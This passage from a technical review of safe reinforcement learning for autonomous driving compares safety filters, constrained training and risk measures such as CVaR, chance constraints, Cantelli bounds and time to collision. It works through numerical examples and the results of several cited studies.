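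$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the condition above and}\quad u_{\min}\le u\le u_{\max}.$$

For the car approaching the lorry at speed $v$, a good choice of $h$ is the distance $D$ minus the braking distance, $h=D-v^2/16$. The condition then becomes a ceiling on acceleration:

$$a\ \le\ 8\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right).$$

At 20 metres per second with $\alpha=1$, the car may hold its speed at 45 metres from the lorry but not accelerate. At 35 metres it must brake at 4 metres per second squared, and at 25 metres at its maximum of 8. With $\alpha=2$ it may hold its speed until 35 metres. A larger $\alpha$ therefore makes the car brake later and harder.

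A barrier based on distance alone doesn't work directly, because acceleration has no immediate effect on how fast the distance changes. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a high-order version of the condition that includes the second derivative of $h$, where acceleration and steering appear. Its filter has one such constraint for each nearby vehicle and road edge, and assumes other vehicles keep a constant velocity.

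They also tighten the constraints when the policy's uncertainty, which they estimate from five critics, is high. When uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, the constraints are looser than the standard condition, so the proof that $h$ stays positive does not apply most of the time.

### Filters and constrained training at an intersection

Li and colleagues compared their method, RUDC, with other filters and with constrained training. A simulated car had to cross a four-lane intersection without traffic lights, choosing its acceleration and steering ten times a second. In one test, the car was given random destinations in ordinary traffic, at 20 vehicles per kilometre. In the other, it had to turn left across oncoming traffic at 30 vehicles per kilometre, which was denser than in training. Each episode ended in success, in a violation such as a collision, or with the car "frozen" (out of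 time without enough progress). The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a violation or with the car frozen.

| Method | Violation, ordinary | Frozen, ordinary | Violation, dense | Frozen, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 21.1 | 3.5 | 35.3 | 3.3 |
| Training with one multiplier | 12.4 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 9.4 |
| Training with a multiplier for each state | 13.6 | 22.1 | 22.3 | 21.6 |
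| Dalal's projection | 22.5 | 0.2 | 36.1 | 0.6 |
| Projection by repeated gradient steps | 11.5 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 1.9 |
| Recovery RL | 15.0 | 42.0 | 15.8 | 47.3 |
| Fixed barriers | 4.6 | 86.2 | 3.4 | 88.1 |
| RUDC without barriers | 10.1 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 1.2 |
| RUDC | 4.5 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Neither filters nor constrained training did better as a group. Dalal's projection was no safer than using no safety method. Li and colleagues attribute this to its linear model, and a one-step model does suit traffic poorly, because danger there builds up over seconds. A projection that repeatedly adjusts the action to lower a cost critic's estimate had fewer violations than either form of constrained training, and it almost never froze. Recovery RL froze in more than 40% of episodes, possibly because of its settings. Li and colleagues gave all the rival safety methods the same limit of 0.2, on a cost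 that combines closeness with collisions.

The clearest evidence for filtering comes from comparing RUDC with and without its barriers. Adding them roughly halved violations in both tests, but a few more episodes froze. Training matters too, since even without barriers RUDC had less than half the violations of the policy with no safety method. RUDC trains on the average of the worst quarter of outcomes instead of the overall average.

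Fixed barriers perform very poorly in the table, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues chose the barrier settings that gave the lowest violation rate, and a car that hardly moves commits few violations. With different settings, the car might have frozen less often. The study also used only three training runs per method, and the results of some methods varied widely between runs.

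### When the filter has a poor model or no safe action

Critics of filters object that somebody still has to supply a model of the machine and its surroundings, or a risk critic, and that a filter is no better than its predictions. Krasowski and colleagues agree that guaranteed safety requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, but they reply that the model can be much simpler than the system as long as it is conservative. For example, a car's filter doesn't need to predict exactly where a cyclist will go, only a region that the cyclist can't leave. Wide regions make the car more cautious, though, and changed dynamics can invalidate even a careful model.

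Learned models are easier to obtain, but they remove the guarantee of safety. RUDC uses a network to correct its barriers' prediction errors. On random driving data, the corrected predictions explained at least 98% of the variation, but the car still violated a safety constraint in 4.5% of ordinary episodes.

There may also be no safe action for the filter to choose. At 20 metres from the lorry, the barrier condition with $\alpha=1$ requires the car to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which it can't do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can conflict with the vehicle's physical limits in this way. The filter's response then depends on its code. A sample filter in Bista's textbook executes the originally proposed action, even though it failed the safety check.

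The best way to handle states with no safe action is to avoid entering them. Krasowski and colleagues count an action as safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers another safe action. If the machine starts in a state with such an action, it will always have one. This is why the barrier in the lorry example subtracts the braking distance. In traffic, however, another driver can cause a crash that no action would prevent, so designers often settle for the weaker guarantee that the car will never cause an accident itself.

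### Whether the policy comes to depend on the filter

A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to be safe. If the filter always brakes the car in time, the policy receives no penalty for proposing full acceleration, and it becomes dangerous as soon as the filter fails or somebody removes it. Adding the filter only after training avoids this, but leaves the policy to explore without protection during training.

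One way to keep the policy from depending on the filter is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. Krasowski and colleagues found that this also improved performance. Even without a penalty, the policy may not become dependent. In recordings of Dalal's spaceship task, the filter intervened less often as training went on because the policy had learned to avoid the walls itself.

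Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, avoid the problem by leaving a finished driving policy unchanged. A second network adds a correction only when the car has left the states from which the original policy would stay safe, but can still get back to them. The correction stops once the car has returned. In one simulated case, the car slowed for a red light under the original policy and collided with another car coming from the side. With the correction, it sped up and passed ahead of the other car, which a backup controller that can only brake could not have done.

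The original policy collided or left the road in 244 of 1,708 simulated scenarios. Correcting its actions as it ran repaired 117 of these failures but made 13 safe scenarios unsafe, which reduced the total to 140. Retraining the whole policy by reinforcement learning repaired almost as many failures (45.5%, against 48.0% for the corrections), but it kept only 59.5% of the safe scenarios safe, so the total rose to about 726. The comparison put retraining at a disadvantage, because the retrained policy learned only from scenarios in which the original had failed. A fairer comparison would also have trained it on scenarios that the original handled well.

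## Which measure of risk to constrain

Most of the methods above limit average cost, which can be the same for a policy that often does slight harm and one that rarely does great harm. Suppose policy A has a cost of 1 on each of 100 trips, while policy B has a cost of 100 on one trip and no cost on the other 99. Both average 1, so a limit on average cost accepts both or rejects both, but other measures of risk distinguish them.

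| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost of at least 10 | 0% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of trips | 1 | 20 |
| Probability of any cost at all | 100% | 1% |

Policy B looks more dangerous if large costs matter most, while policy A looks more dangerous if any cost counts as a failure. The choice of measure therefore affects how strict a limit is and can also change which policy counts as safer.

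### What each measure leaves out

Let $C$ be the total cost of one trip. A limit on expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$, does not account for how much the cost varies from trip to trip.

A chance constraint, $\Pr(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon$, limits the probability that cost exceeds a threshold $\ell$. In finance the same requirement is a limit on value at risk (VaR), the lowest threshold that cost exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The constraint does not limit how far cost goes beyond the threshold. If B's one bad trip cost a million instead of 100, B's probability of reaching a cost of 10 would still be 1%.

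VaR can also understate combined risk when hazards are assessed separately. Suppose a route has two independent hazards, each with a 4% chance of a cost of 100. At $\varepsilon=5\%$, each hazard alone has a VaR of 0. The chance of incurring a cost from at least one of them is 7.8%, so the whole route has a VaR of 100.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a stated worst fraction $\alpha$ of trips:

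$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\eta\Big(\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big).$$

For B and the worst 5%, the minimum is at $\eta=0$ and equals $1/0.05=20$. CVaR does respond to the size of a disaster, and the CVaR of two combined hazards never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) considers only measures with this property and a few related ones, and chooses CVaR among them because it distinguishes between events in the tail. It still averages over the tail, however. B has the same CVaR as a policy that costs 20 on five trips. (Notation varies: in some papers the worst 5% is $\alpha=0.95$.)

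The strictest requirement is that the policy never violates a constraint. This ignores how severe or likely a violation is, so a policy fails if it could cause a scratch or a fatal crash, even with a probability of one in a billion. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) notes that constraints which must hold with probability 1 usually give safer policies but lower reward.

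The same total cost can also be spread over short violations or concentrated in a long one. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths with similar total costs. The agent spends eight steps in a row in a forbidden zone on one path and at most three in a row on the other. They argue that long violations do more harm and also teach the agent less about where the boundary is. To calculate their metric, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), they divide the longest unbroken run of costly steps in each episode by the episode's length, take the highest result in each batch of episodes, and average these over a stage of training.

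EMCC can differ between methods even when their overall rate of costly steps is the same. On one of Eckel and colleagues' tasks, CPO and a CVaR method called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training, the EMCC over the worst 10% of batches was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. The true gap may be larger, because CPO's batches had ten episodes each and WCSAC's had one, and the maximum over ten episodes tends to be higher. But a low EMCC doesn't prove that a policy is safe. One multiplier method had low values because it had learned a short route straight through the forbidden zone. Eckel and colleagues use EMCC to evaluate training and leave its use as a training objective to future work.

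### Why average cost is easier to limit

Expected cost depends only on how often each action is taken in each state. Training can therefore subtract a weighted cost from the reward at every step, as Lagrangian methods do. The probability of exceeding a threshold also depends on which costs occur on the same trip. For example, two costs of 6 exceed a threshold of 10 if they occur on the same trip but not if they occur on separate trips, although the average cost over the two trips is the same.

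One remedy is to include the cost so far in the state. A car can then treat a limit on the whole trip as a limit on each step, by requiring that the next cost not exceed the remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues prove that the two requirements are equivalent if costs are never negative.

Another is to limit an average that is always at least as large as the probability. If $N$ is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then

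$$\Pr(N\ge1)\le\mathbb{E}[N],$$

so keeping the expected number below 0.01 keeps the probability of any unsafe step below 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost itself. With a permitted probability of $\delta$ and $T+1$ steps, an unsafe step costs $1-\delta/(T+1)$ and a safe one costs $-\delta/(T+1)$. Without discounting, these add up to $N-\delta$, so an expected total of at most zero guarantees the probability limit. Discounting introduces an error of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, which a slightly tighter limit can remove.

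Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps is a cautious way to limit the probability of a violation. If policy B's cost of 100 represents 100 unsafe steps on a single trip, its expected number of unsafe steps is 1. That is 100 times a limit of 0.01, even though its probability of a violation is exactly 1%.

Constraining the probability directly avoids this, but *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) notes that the set of acceptable policies is then generally nonconvex, and that a small error in the model can change whether a policy is acceptable. For example, with a threshold of 100 and a permitted probability of 0.5%, Policy B passes if its bad trip costs 100 but fails if it costs 101.

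### Trust-region CVaR

A trust-region method for CVaR has to predict the tail of a policy that nobody has run. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, simplify this by assuming that total cost has a Gaussian distribution, so that the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ determine the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\mu+k_\alpha\,\sigma,\qquad k_\alpha=\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

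where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. Their experiments limit the worst 12.5% of outcomes, for which $k_\alpha$ is about 1.65.

To estimate the variance, an extra critic $S(s)$ learns the expected *square* of future cost. Future cost is the present cost $c$ plus $\gamma$ times the cost from the next state $s'$ onwards. Squaring that sum gives

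$$S(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[c^2+2\gamma\,c\,V_C(s')+\gamma^2S(s')\big],$$

where $V_C$ is the ordinary cost critic. TRC then forms a surrogate for the mean and another for the square, much as CPO does for expected cost, and combines them into a predicted CVaR. Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR, but they drop the part that grows with the size of the policy change, because keeping it would make the steps too small. The rest follows CPO, with a recovery step that reduces CVaR alone.

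Kim and Oh tested TRC on simulated robots that had to reach goals among eight hazards. With the point robot, TRC's CVaR was 0.017 per step, within the limit of 0.025, while CPO's was 0.058. CPO's *average* cost was only 0.020, so the difference was mostly in the tail of the cost distribution. Kim and Oh tried three limits on CPO's average cost and reported the best result, which made the comparison fair to CPO.

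They also moved policies from simulation to a real wheeled robot without further training. In ten runs each, TRC never hit an obstacle and had a total reward of 12.5, while CPO hit an obstacle in four of its ten runs and had a total reward of 3.2. WCSAC, which limits CVaR with a multiplier, also had no collisions, but its total reward was −0.6.

The formula assumes a Gaussian distribution, which can make it very inaccurate for rare outcomes. For policy B, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9.95, it gives an average of 21.5 over the worst 5% of trips, close to the true 20. Over the worst 1%, it gives 27.5, when the true average is 100. Kim and Oh used the same formula to calculate the CVaRs they report, so those figures can't be used to detect this kind of error. Their collision counts don't depend on the formula, but ten runs are too few to measure how often a rare event happens.

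### Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization

Cantelli's inequality bounds a tail without assuming any particular distribution. For a threshold $\ell$ above the mean,

$$\Pr(C\ge\ell)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

Policy B's cost has a variance of 99, so the probability that it is at least 10 is at most $99/(99+81)=0.55$. The true probability is 0.01, but a tighter bound would require knowing more about the distribution than its mean and variance.

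Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the inequality into a training method called Canary. Requiring the bound to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac1\varepsilon-1}\ \le\ \ell .$$

At $\varepsilon=2\%$, the Cantelli condition requires the average cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, while the Gaussian formula for CVaR requires only 2.4. At this $\varepsilon$, policy B meets a VaR limit of 0 or more, a CVaR limit of 50 or more, and the Cantelli condition for limits of about 71 or more. Every policy that meets the Cantelli condition also meets the CVaR limit, and every policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the limit on probability.

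Canary needs the expected square of the total cost as a sum over steps. Without discounting, the square is

$$C^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2\,y_t\,c_t\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the cost accumulated before step $t$. If a trip has costs of 1 and then 2, the terms are 1 and $4+4$, which add up to 9. A cost therefore counts for more on a trip that has already gone badly, and the policy has to know $y_t$, which Canary adds to the state. Each update is then a CPO step with two limits, one on average cost and one on the Cantelli condition. If the Cantelli condition is out of reach, Canary moves towards it while keeping average cost within its limit. If average cost is also out of reach, Canary reduces that first.

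The method inherits CPO's loose worst-case bound, which guarantees nothing in the experiments because it becomes infinite when costs are undiscounted.

A better argument for Canary is that its estimates use more of the data. With 1,000 episodes and $\varepsilon=1\%$, an estimate of CVaR uses about 10 episodes. A direct estimate of the violation probability relies on the episodes that broke the limit, and there may be only two or three. The mean and variance use every episode with any cost. Tangri and Calliess prove that the relative variance of their mean and variance estimates stays bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, while that of the CVaR estimate grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ and that of the direct estimate grows in proportion to one over the violation probability. Canary's advantage depends on costs being common. All 1,000 episodes from policy A are useful, but only about 10 from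 policy B are, which is no more than a direct count would use.

Tangri and Calliess compared methods on three tasks, with a permitted violation probability of 2% and 30 runs each. EcoAnt uses a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal involves navigating among hazards, and IcyLake is set on a small grid with icy tiles. The table gives the violation probability and reward in the second half of training.

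| Task | Canary | CPO with a CVaR limit | CPO with a limit on violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2%, reward 81 | 3.8%, reward 123 | 3.0%, reward 203 |
| PointGoal | 1.1%, reward 4.0 | 1.5%, reward 6.4 | 6.0%, reward 12.1 |
| IcyLake | 1.6%, reward 0.67 | 2.0%, reward 0.93 | 4.1%, reward 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task and the lowest reward of the three methods. All of its EcoAnt runs met the 2% limit, as did 87% of its runs on each of the other tasks. On PointGoal, the CVaR method was just as reliable and got a higher reward.

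None of Canary's runs on EcoAnt and PointGoal met the Cantelli condition, but most still met the 2% limit because the condition is so conservative. The EcoAnt policies typically ended with an average cost 6.1 standard deviations below the cost limit. If costs were Gaussian, the violation probability would be around one in a billion, but the observed rate was about two million times higher. A Gaussian estimate can therefore greatly understate the probability of rare events, which is a good reason to distrust it when the permitted probability is small.

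### Safe now but unable to stop

These measures all describe the total cost of an episode. They don't directly identify when harm becomes unavoidable. The car in the lorry example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it brakes fully from 24 metres away and can't swerve, it still hits the lorry two seconds later, at 4 metres per second.

The car at 24 metres is outside the feasible set of every policy. At 26 metres, whether it is in the feasible set depends on the policy. A policy that brakes fully at once stops the car with a metre to spare, while one that waits a tenth of a second travels two metres before braking and crashes.

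Reachability analysis computes such sets from a model of the machine and the disturbances it may meet. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantees can be strong but the computation may scale poorly to problems with many dimensions. One compromise is to train with an easier measure and check feasibility at the end. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of total cost during training, then applies reachability analysis to the finished policy.

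### The Constraint Aggregation Function

Hao and colleagues instead train a critic to estimate how close a policy is to leaving its feasible set. They call the estimated quantity the Constraint Aggregation Function (CAF), and CCPO uses it to determine the risk direction for its updates.

The construction starts with a score for the present state $x$. Let $H(x)$ be a smooth combination of the amounts by which the state breaks each constraint, which is zero if it breaks none. The score is

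$$s(x)=1-e^{-\varpi H(x)},$$

where $\varpi$ sets the sensitivity. It is zero in a safe state and approaches 1 as the violation grows. The CAF adds up future scores under the policy $\pi$, but gives less weight to whatever follows a violation:

$$F^\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,w_t\,s(x_t)\Big],\qquad w_0=1,\quad w_{t+1}=w_t\big(1-s(x_t)\big).$$

Each product $w_ts(x_t)$ equals $w_t-w_{t+1}$, so the products add up to at most 1, and $F^\pi$ always lies between 0 and 1.

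To get a rule that a critic can learn from, separate the term for the present state, which is $s(x)$. Every later term contains the factor $\gamma(1-s(x))$, and what remains after removing it is the same sum started from the next state $x'$. Therefore

$$F^\pi(x)=s(x)+\gamma\big(1-s(x)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[F^\pi(x')\big].$$

Applying this rule repeatedly shrinks any error by at least a factor of $\gamma$ each time, so the rule has exactly one solution.

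The CAF $F^\pi(x)$ is zero exactly when $x$ is in the policy's feasible set. If the policy never breaks a constraint, every score is zero and so is $F^\pi$. If it does break one, the first violation, at step $t^*$, adds $\gamma^{t^*}s(x_{t^*})>0$, because no earlier score has reduced its weight. For the car at 24 metres, the crash is 20 steps away at ten steps per second. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a score close to 1 on impact, the CAF is about $0.99^{20}\approx0.82$.

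CAF values above zero are harder to interpret, because a certain crash 300 steps ahead and a 5% chance of a crash now both give about 0.05. An engineer who can tolerate a 1% crash rate can't translate that rate into a limit on the CAF. Even zero is only approximate in practice, because the code uses a smoothed measure of violation that is slightly positive in safe states.

The signal also fades once a violation is severe. Training judges an action by how much it lowers the CAF compared with the policy's average action. Subtracting the value of the chosen action from the recursion gives

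$$A_{\text{risk}}=\gamma\big(1-s(x)\big)\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[F^\pi(x')\big]-F^\pi(x'_{\text{chosen}})\Big).$$

If the chosen action leads to a state whose CAF is 0.3 lower than average, the advantage is 0.297 when the current state is safe but only 0.0297 when its score is 0.9. Hao and colleagues consider this useful because it keeps risk from dominating some updates when it is too late to do much. They acknowledge that the signal is better for avoiding violations than for recovering from them. It therefore suits collisions but not lane departures from which the car can still steer back.

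In the emergency-braking test, the learned boundary closely followed the true stopping boundary, except where the car had rarely explored. On a navigation task, 4.9% of CCPO's episodes had a violation, compared with 42.8% for PCRPO, which also projects gradients but uses expected cost. This suggests that the choice of risk measure matters, but the two methods also weight their gradients differently, and a method with a budget for average cost may be allowed a few violations in every episode.

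### Whether a stricter measure makes policies safer

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how far average cost can understate the cost of the worst episodes. They ran 100 test episodes for each policy from five standard methods on three navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. However, CPO on the PointGoal1 task was the only one of the nine combinations of method and task that met the limit on average cost, with an average of 19 overall and 139 in the worst 10% of episodes. The other eight show that the methods failed to meet the limit, which is a different problem from constraining the wrong measure.

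Changing the target didn't help on these tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried learned feasibility estimates, adding the remaining budget to the state, a multiplier based on CVaR, and a critic that predicts the full cost distribution. None brought CVaR within the limit on PointGoal1. As they penalised cost more heavily, reward fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130.

On simulated running tasks, several measures worked. For two of the robots, one method kept the worst 10% of episodes within the limit in every run, whether it penalised CVaR or average cost. Ordinary multiplier methods also produced safe tails when the researchers set a lower limit on average cost, though they tried this with only one run each. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the task matters more than the measure, because a tail is controllable when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. On one navigation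 task, only 7% of episodes were both.

Kim and Oh's results seem to conflict with this, since they report a CVaR equivalent to 17 per 1,000 steps on a similar navigation task. This could be because their cost rises before the robot enters a hazard, which provides an earlier training signal, or because their Gaussian formula understates the tail. Tetteh and Fleming didn't test TRC, so it isn't clear which explanation is right.

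An experiment to decide between the measures would change only the measure and keep the learning algorithm, the critics' training data and the tasks the same. It would try many limits for each measure, including tighter limits on average cost, and compare policies that earn equal reward, because almost any measure can make a policy safe if the policy is allowed to give up on the task. It should measure safety by a harm that none of the methods was trained on, such as the number and speed of collisions, and include both tasks where costs are frequent and tasks where they are rare. It would also need far more than 100 episodes per policy, since estimating a 1% collision rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000. If a tighter limit on average cost then gave the same reward and the same collisions as CVaR, the extra work of estimating tails would be unnecessary.

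## How risk is measured in autonomous driving

Average cost, CVaR and the probability of a violation all depend on what a designer counts as cost at each moment of a drive. The simplest choice is to count only crashes, but crashes are too rare to learn much from. Many researchers therefore also assign a cost to dangerous situations that haven't led to a crash, which requires them to express the danger in a traffic scene as a number.

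### Time to collision

A popular measure of risk is time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speed and direction. For a car approaching something straight ahead, TTC is the distance divided by the closing speed.

Time to collision (TTC) alone doesn't show whether a car can still stop. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 24 metres from an obstacle, has a TTC of 1.2 seconds. So does a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 12 metres away. If both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the faster car needs 25 metres to stop and crashes, while the slower one needs 6.25 metres and stops with almost half the distance to spare. The lowest safe TTC is therefore 1.25 seconds for the faster car and 0.63 seconds for the slower one.

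Time-to-collision (TTC) also doesn't capture the risk of tailgating. When one car follows another at the same speed, the TTC is infinite, even if the gap is only a metre.

One remedy for the stopping problem is to calculate how hard the car would have to brake. The required deceleration is $v^2/2D$ for a closing speed $v$ and a distance $D$, which gives 8.3 metres per second squared for the faster car and 4.2 for the slower one. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure alongside TTC to identify dangerous vehicles nearby.

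Another remedy is a threshold that rises with speed. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, contains one for vehicles that cut in. If the other vehicle has been visibly moving over for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid hitting it whenever the TTC in seconds exceeds

$$\frac{v}{2\times 6}+0.35 .$$

The time-to-collision (TTC) threshold corresponds to braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. It is 1.18 seconds at a closing speed of 10 metres per second and 2.02 seconds at 20. At a TTC of 1.2 seconds, the rule therefore requires a car closing at 10 metres per second to avoid the crash, but not one closing at 20.

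### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who kept the safety rules out of the learning in their 2016 system, proposed a fuller set of rules in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule gives the distance a car must keep from the one ahead so that it can stop in time even if the front car brakes as hard as it can:

$$d_{\min}=\max\Big(0,\ v_r\tau+\tfrac12a\tau^2+\frac{(v_r+a\tau)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\Big).$$

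Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\tau$ and then brakes at only $b_r$, while the front car brakes at $b_f$. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

Suppose that both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking from 21 metres per second. The front car covers 25 metres while braking, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different distances.

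| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 | 12.8 m |
| Front car brakes at only 4 | 15.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 65.4 m |

These assumptions also determine how much traffic a road can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and travels at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres and about 4,040 with gaps of 12.8 metres. A person has to decide how cautious the assumed values should be, because no learning algorithm can.

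RSS can supply a training cost, such as the fraction by which the gap falls short of the safe distance. For two cars driving at 20 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, this cost would be about 0.5, while a TTC-based cost would be zero. RSS also assigns fault. The rear car is responsible for keeping a safe gap, so a driver who brakes hard for a good reason isn't to blame for a rear-end crash. A car that follows all the rules should never cause a crash if its sensors are accurate and the assumed values hold.

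### Multiplying the chance of a crash by its harm

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, multiply an estimated crash probability $P$ by the harm $H$ that the crash would do:

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{TTC}}{1.5}\Big)^2,\qquad H=\frac{m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{car}}+m_{\text{other}}}\;\|v_{\text{car}}-v_{\text{other}}\| .$$

$P$ is zero when the TTC is above 1.5 seconds. $H$ is the change in the car's own velocity if the two vehicles collide and then move together. For the two cars with a TTC of 1.2 seconds, $P$ is 0.04. If the obstacle is a stationary car of equal mass, the score $PH$ is 0.4 for the faster car and 0.2 for the slower one. The faster car's score is only twice as high, although its crash is unavoidable and the slower car's is easy to avoid.

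A more serious problem is that $H$ leaves out what happens to the other party. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 5 metres per second hits a cyclist who is crossing at 6 metres per second and weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The car's velocity changes by 0.44 metres per second, which is the value of $H$, and the cyclist's changes by 7.4. If a car of the same mass were crossing in the cyclist's place, $H$ would be 3.9. The formula therefore rates the crash with the cyclist as about one-ninth as harmful as the crash with the other car.

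The method compensates with a separate priority for cyclists, which enters through the policy update. Each hazard $k$ has its own costs and multipliers $\lambda_k$, and the method multiplies each penalty by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u_k}},\qquad u_k=\ln\lambda_k+\rho_k+3\Delta_k .$$

The priority $\rho_k$ is 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for a car alongside and −2 for a car behind. $\Delta_k$ is mainly the cost advantage of the action, $A_{C_k}$. Training then replaces the usual advantage with

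$$A=\frac{A_R-\sum_k w_k\lambda_kA_{C_k}}{1+\sum_k\lambda_k},$$

where $A_R$ is the reward advantage. With a multiplier of 1 and an action of average risk, the weight is 0.5 for the cyclist and 0.12 for the car behind. If the action's cost is 1 above average, the weights rise to 0.95 and 0.73. If it is 1 below average, the cyclist's weight falls to 0.05. The update thus punishes dangerous actions heavily but gives little credit for unusually safe ones.

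Lian and colleagues introduced these weights because safety requirements can conflict with each other as well as with reward. Braking for a cyclist, for instance, makes a rear-end crash more likely. When they trained an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policy, the gradients of some pairs of safety costs often pointed in opposing directions.

The method was tested at an intersection with traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator. A cyclist runs the red light and then rides straight on (40% of the time), gives way (30%) or hesitates and then speeds up (30%). Another car follows one metre behind the automated car, and a third drives alongside and may change lanes. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

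| Method | All collisions | Cyclist | Car behind | Car alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limits | 44.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| CPO | 34.3 | 21.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CRPO | 16.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| BAP-SRL | 9.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

BAP-SRL also drove faster than the other constrained methods in the table, but its ride was the least smooth of all nine methods tested.

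When Lian and colleagues gave every hazard the same low priority, collisions doubled to 18%, and collisions with the cyclist rose from 2% to 9%. Even with the original priorities, the policy exceeded its limits. Each crash costs 50 and the limit on crash cost is 0.1 per hazard, so the policy is allowed one collision with each hazard in 500 episodes. The actual rates were 10 to 20 times higher. These figures come from roughly 100 test episodes, so the gap between 9% and 16.5% could be partly chance.

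### Distance and paired critics

Li and colleagues used a simpler cost for the constrained methods they compared with RUDC. It starts to rise when the car comes within 3 metres of another vehicle or the road edge and reaches its maximum of about 1 at a distance of 1 metre. Colliding or leaving the road adds 5.

Two critics estimate the future cost, and training uses the higher estimate:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q_R-\lambda\,(\max(Q_{C,1},Q_{C,2})-0.2)\big].$$

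The policy favours actions with a low predicted cost, so it tends to choose actions whose cost a single critic has underestimated. Taking the higher of two estimates makes underestimates less likely.

Better critics can't make up for a cost that appears too late. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a car goes from 3 metres to 1 metre away in 0.2 seconds, which allows only two decisions at ten per second. The cost can also be too strict at low speed. If it rises in a straight line between those distances, a single step at 2 metres from another car has a cost of 0.5, which is more than the whole limit of 0.2. This may help explain why Recovery RL froze so often in the tests. RUDC has no separate cost and instead subtracts penalties for closeness and collisions from the reward.

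### Predicting what other drivers will do

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses predicted danger as the constraint. A group of networks predicts the next traffic state and its cost. The method borrows level-$k$ reasoning from game theory, in which each player assumes the others reason one level less deeply. Here, each level is a network that takes the previous level's prediction as an extra input, and the method doesn't model what other drivers want.

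The risk of an action is

$$f=0.9\,\hat c+0.1\,\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted probability of a violation, such as a collision or running a red light, and $\hat\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The uncertainty combines randomness in the traffic with disagreement between the networks, and it grows with the speed difference between vehicles. When it is high, the method predicts fewer steps ahead, because errors build up with each step.

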